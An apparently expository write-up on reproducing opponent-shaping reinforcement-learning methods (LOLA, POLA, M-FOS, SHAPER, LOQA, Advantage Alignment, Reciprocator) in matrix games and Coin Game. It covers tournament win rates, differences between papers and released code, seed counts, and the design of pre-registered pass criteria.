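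Even in a zero-sum game, the agent with the most wins may not have the highest average return, because victories differ in size. In the Matching Pennies tournament of Lee and colleagues, DUOS won all six of its pairings and SHAPER won five, but SHAPER had the higher average return, 0.12 against 0.07, because it beat M-FOS by 0.35 per round. DUOS beat SHAPER by 0.02 and POLA-OM by 0.004. Training against exploiters had doubled DUOS's wins from three to six and raised its average return by 0.04.

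The margin is relevant to a claim that a shaper exploits its opponent, but only alongside both players' returns. In a 1.05 to 1.04 win, both players almost always defect, while a 3.96 to 0.90 win is exploitation.

Win rates can also help compare two methods that face the same partners. A method's win rate is then the share of partners with whom it earns more than the other method does, so neither method gains by hurting its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS earned more than M-FOS against five of their seven shared opponents, although it lost when the two played each other.

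## Attempts to reproduce shaping results

Before running their tournaments, Lee and colleagues had to build a working version of each rival method, and they published the checks they used to test these versions. Several methods passed easily, but LOQA and Advantage Alignment failed, so they left both out of the tournaments. Most of the checks used only two to eight training runs, and several of the failures could have causes other than a faulty original result.

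### Earlier re-runs of LOLA

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues trained LOLA again in the Prisoner's Dilemma while developing POLA, and reported the results in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). Their team included Jakob Foerster, the first author of the LOLA paper, so this was not an outside check.

The researchers used agents that remembered one round, and calculated returns exactly. With one parameter for each of the five possible situations, LOLA again learned tit-for-tat. The researchers then changed only how the parameters represented the policy. One version used a neural network. Another, which they call pre-conditioned, replaced the five parameters with fixed linear combinations of five new ones. This version can still represent every policy, but a gradient step from the same policy produces a different one.

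The table gives the average probability of cooperating over 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to those of Foerster and colleagues.

| Learner and policy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the other cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, five parameters | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, five parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
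| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, pre-conditioned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The pre-conditioned agents never cooperate in the first round, so a pair of them defects throughout. The neural-network averages may not describe any single run, since an average of 0.41 could mean that agents learned to sustain cooperation in about two runs in five.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain these failures. Zhao and colleagues adjusted LOLA's step sizes until the results stopped improving, and reported the best settings. In two controls, naive learners never found tit-for-tat, and no algorithm learned to cooperate when the payoffs were changed so that cooperation no longer benefited the pair.

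Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original program for LOLA's Coin Game experiment, including one that always gave the coin to the red player when both players reached it together. They concluded that these bugs make the original results irreproducible. In their corrected game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect, and results were similar with seven other values of the learning rate the agents assumed for their opponent. But they had also changed the gradient estimator, shortened the episodes and used a larger network of a different type, so they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

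*COLA* re-examined LOLA's theory rather than its scores. LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive. A natural fix is for it to assume a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that assumes a LOLA opponent, and so on. The paper shows that this sequence does not always converge, even in simple quadratic games. It also shows that, contrary to earlier belief, making the two players' assumptions consistent does not guarantee that they reach the game's stable fixed points.

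### What Lee and colleagues checked

Lee and colleagues wrote down every check and its pass rule before running it, except for one later diagnostic. They used new seeds and compared the results with published ones where the settings allowed.

Several results reproduced well in the matrix games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA averaged −1.04 per round, compared with −1.06 in the original paper, and naive learners averaged −1.98 in both. The researchers' version of POLA matched the original code to within a billionth, which shows that the two programs calculate the same thing. M-FOS scored −0.476 and −0.474 with two seeds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against a target of −0.51 ± 0.10. In Matching Pennies it scored 0.194, compared with the 0.20 reported by Lu and colleagues.

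Other checks counted the seeds that passed. LOQA (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an opponent favours actions with higher expected returns, and steers the opponent by changing those returns. The check required at least two of three seeds to reproduce the tit-for-tat-like policy in the paper's first figure. The last column below gives the exact binomial interval for the true success rate.

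| Check | Seeds that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA, Prisoner's Dilemma, settings in the paper | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| LOQA, Prisoner's Dilemma, settings in the code | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Advantage Alignment, Prisoner's Dilemma, rebuilt | 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |
| SHAPER, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| M-FOS, Coin Game, against naive learners | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| M-FOS, Coin Game, trained for self-play | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
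| Reciprocator, Prisoner's Dilemma, printed formula | 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| Reciprocator, Prisoner's Dilemma, released code | 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |

These success rates apply to each method as Lee and colleagues ran it. The original program might have a different rate.

Of the results here, only Reciprocator's clearly show a difference between two versions of a method. If the formula and the code worked equally well, a split of none in eight against eight in eight would have a probability of 0.00016. LOQA succeeded on one seed in three and M-FOS on two, and that difference of a single seed is why M-FOS passed the two-in-three rule and LOQA failed it. Any success rate from 9% to 91% is compatible with both results.

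In the self-play check, the three M-FOS runs scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, with a mean of 15.2. The threshold was 15.4, so the mean fell just short and two of the three runs failed.

SHAPER's failure was different because Lee and colleagues were not trying to match a published score. Khan and colleagues had trained SHAPER over lifetimes of 100 matches of 100 rounds, while the tournaments used 50 matches of 20 rounds. A model trained in the long format averaged 3.63 in that format but 2.67 in the short one. Lee and colleagues checked whether training in the short format would recover half of this loss, which required a score of 3.15. The three runs averaged 2.97, recovering 31% of the loss. This shows that the method adapted poorly to shorter lifetimes in this game, but it does not contradict the original result. In Matching Pennies, SHAPER easily passed thresholds set in the same way.

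The researchers also rebuilt COALA-PG, for which no code is available. Their version learned to shape naive learners, and did so faster than the original. But it failed to reproduce the experiment that mixed naive learners with other shapers, scoring 0.035 against a threshold of 0.5. As a diagnostic added afterwards, they repeated the mixed experiment with the number of optimiser steps given in the original paper, and it failed again. The number of steps is therefore an unlikely cause, but there may be an error elsewhere in the reconstruction.

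### Differences between papers and code

For at least four methods, the printed description and the released code differ.

| Method and game | In the paper | In the released code | Result in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Matching Pennies | learning rate 0.0002 | learning rate 0.002 | 0.134 with the paper's rate, 0.194 with the code's |
| SHAPER, Prisoner's Dilemma | 25 memory units, 5,000 generations, learning rate 0.01 | 16 units, 1,000 generations, learning rate 0.1 | 2.97 with the code's settings |
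| Reciprocator, Prisoner's Dilemma | one reward formula | another formula | 0 of 8 with the paper's, 8 of 8 with the code's |
| LOQA, Prisoner's Dilemma | two-step estimate of the opponent's returns | full-return estimate named as the main condition | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's |

A researcher working only from the papers would have rejected Reciprocator and underrated M-FOS. SHAPER might have met the standard with the longer training described in its paper, although the network size in the code matches a parameter count given elsewhere in that paper.

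The description of LOQA in the last row comes from MiladInk, the account that hosts the *LOQA* code. Its instructions include a command for the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, but the command leaves the choice of estimate and the training length to default settings. Aghajohari and colleagues give the training length as 4,500 iterations in the paper's text and 7,000 in the figure's caption.

Training length matters for this method. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that agents eventually cooperate all the time and then become less likely to retaliate, because they no longer meet defection. A run in which agents play something like tit-for-tat at 4,500 iterations may therefore fail at 7,000. Lee and colleagues report only how many seeds passed, so readers cannot tell whether agents in the failed runs never learned to cooperate or had stopped retaliating.

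### Seed luck, missing details and new errors

How well seed luck could explain the LOQA results depends on how often the original method succeeds. If it succeeds in 70% of runs under both settings, six runs would include at most one success about 1% of the time. At a 50% success rate, this rises to 11%. Aghajohari and colleagues combine ten seeds in their plots and do not state how many runs learned a policy like tit-for-tat. Compared with one success in three runs, ten successes in ten would give p = 0.04, and seven in ten would give p = 0.51.

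Software could also be the cause. MiladInk warns that newer versions of JAX and Flax, the libraries LOQA uses, might break the code, and recalls that a change in Flax during development first looked like a mistake in LOQA itself.

The best way to separate these causes is to first run the original seeds, 42 to 51, with the original library versions. If those runs reproduce the figure, the installation works, and running new seeds will then show how often the method succeeds. If they do not, something in the software, hardware or default settings has changed, and running more seeds would only measure the success rate of a different program. Lee and colleagues used new seeds, which is the right choice for testing a method but makes a failure harder to diagnose.

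The repository for *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) includes code for a negotiation game and a harvesting game, but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lee and colleagues first adapted that code, without success, and then rebuilt Advantage Alignment on LOQA's code. This was reasonable because the method builds on LOQA's ideas. But LOQA's code had just failed its own reproduction check. A fault in the shared code could have caused both failures, so they are not independent evidence against the two methods.

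The payoffs were also unknown. Lee and colleagues ran three seeds with the standard payoffs, which range from −3 to 0, then three more with 1.5 added to every payoff. Adding a constant does not change the players' incentives, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it also does not affect learning if the agent estimates future reward accurately. That estimate is poor early in training, so the shift was worth trying.

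The scale of the payoffs may matter more, but neither attempt changed it, so the six runs don't show whether a different scale would have worked. Advantage Alignment adds a term to a player's own advantage. This term is a product of two advantages, weighted by β, so multiplying every payoff by c multiplies the player's own advantage by c but the added term by c². Unless the program rescales the advantages, the same β then gives the added term c times as much relative weight. A published value of β is therefore hard to use without knowing the payoffs.

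Even a small, fully described change to a method can reverse a result. Lu and colleagues recorded an average of −0.94 for M-FOS against LOLA in Chicken with a random policy in the first match, but 0.5 when M-FOS could also learn that policy.

Lee and colleagues' paper dates from November 2026, and neither repository's notes mention its checks.

### Testing one's own rivals

Lee and colleagues were checking methods that compete with their own, DUOS. Researchers in that position have less reason to keep looking for an error after a competing method fails, and any method they exclude might have won the tournament.

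Several of their decisions went against this interest. They switched to the released code when Reciprocator's printed formula failed. For M-FOS, they used the higher learning rate and kept a version that was stronger in Coin Game than the published one. They included SHAPER even though it had failed its check, and it finished ahead of DUOS in Matching Pennies, Stag Hunt and Coin Game. The rules set in advance also limited their freedom, although they chose those rules themselves.

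Trying several versions of a rival method helps it, but also makes it more likely that one version passes by luck. Suppose a method reaches the target in 30% of runs, and passes if it reaches the target with at least two of three seeds. One version passes 22% of the time. With two equally good versions, at least one passes 39% of the time. The rule for passing should therefore specify the number of versions.

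Aghajohari and colleagues had also compared LOQA with two rival methods, POLA and M-FOS, on larger Coin Game boards. They explain that they set the two easier thresholds so that every method would pass, and set the hardest one high because LOQA reached much higher returns on large boards. All three LOQA runs met the hardest threshold on boards up to six cells wide, while every POLA and M-FOS run missed it on boards wider than three. LOQA may well be better on large boards, but they chose the hardest threshold after seeing its returns, so meeting it adds no evidence beyond those returns.

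### Designing a check

If the aim is to reproduce the original method, a pass criterion set in advance should have both an upper and a lower limit. In Coin Game, M-FOS had to reach a return of at least 33.2 while its opponent's return was −18.5 or below. The re-run passed with 70.89 and −75.00, although it behaved quite differently from the published agent. A window like the ± 0.10 used in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have caught such a difference. A one-sided criterion is enough if the aim is only to check that a rival method is strong enough to include in the comparison.

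The rule should also specify when to measure. Lee and colleagues scored M-FOS over the last 50 of 1,000 updates. In the comparison on larger boards, Aghajohari and colleagues recorded the first time each run crossed a threshold, but an unstable run can cross it briefly and then fall back.

Control runs show whether a pass threshold can detect the method's effect. Reciprocator's Coin Game check measured the share of a naive learner's collected coins that were its own colour. In the Reciprocator runs, this share had to reach 0.52 in at least three of four seeds and average at least 0.56. In control runs with two naive learners, it had to stay at or below 0.52. All four Reciprocator runs passed, with an average of 0.617, but the two controls gave 0.473 and 0.531. Lee and colleagues called the check uninformative because one pair of naive learners had passed the single-seed threshold without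 any shaping.

The average of 0.617 still suggests some effect, but two controls are too few to confirm it. Even if all four Reciprocator runs had scored above both controls, a two-sided rank test would give p = 2/15, or 0.13. With four controls, the same separation would give p = 0.03. With only two controls, it is also easy to miss that a threshold is too low. If naive pairs exceed it 30% of the time, both controls will stay below it in 49% of experiments.

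The number of seeds determines how often a rule makes the wrong decision. The table compares a method that reaches the target in 80% of runs with one that does so in 30%.

| Pass rule | Chance of passing at 80% | Chance of passing at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 seeds | 90% | 22% |
| 5 of 8 seeds | 94% | 6% |
| 6 of 10 seeds | 97% | 5% |

The rule for Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma was five of eight, which already separates the two cases well. Using only three seeds is harder to avoid when training takes a long time. One POLA run in Coin Game took Zhao and colleagues about a day on one GPU. But Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA in the Prisoner's Dilemma in about 15 minutes, so 20 seeds would take roughly five hours on the same hardware.
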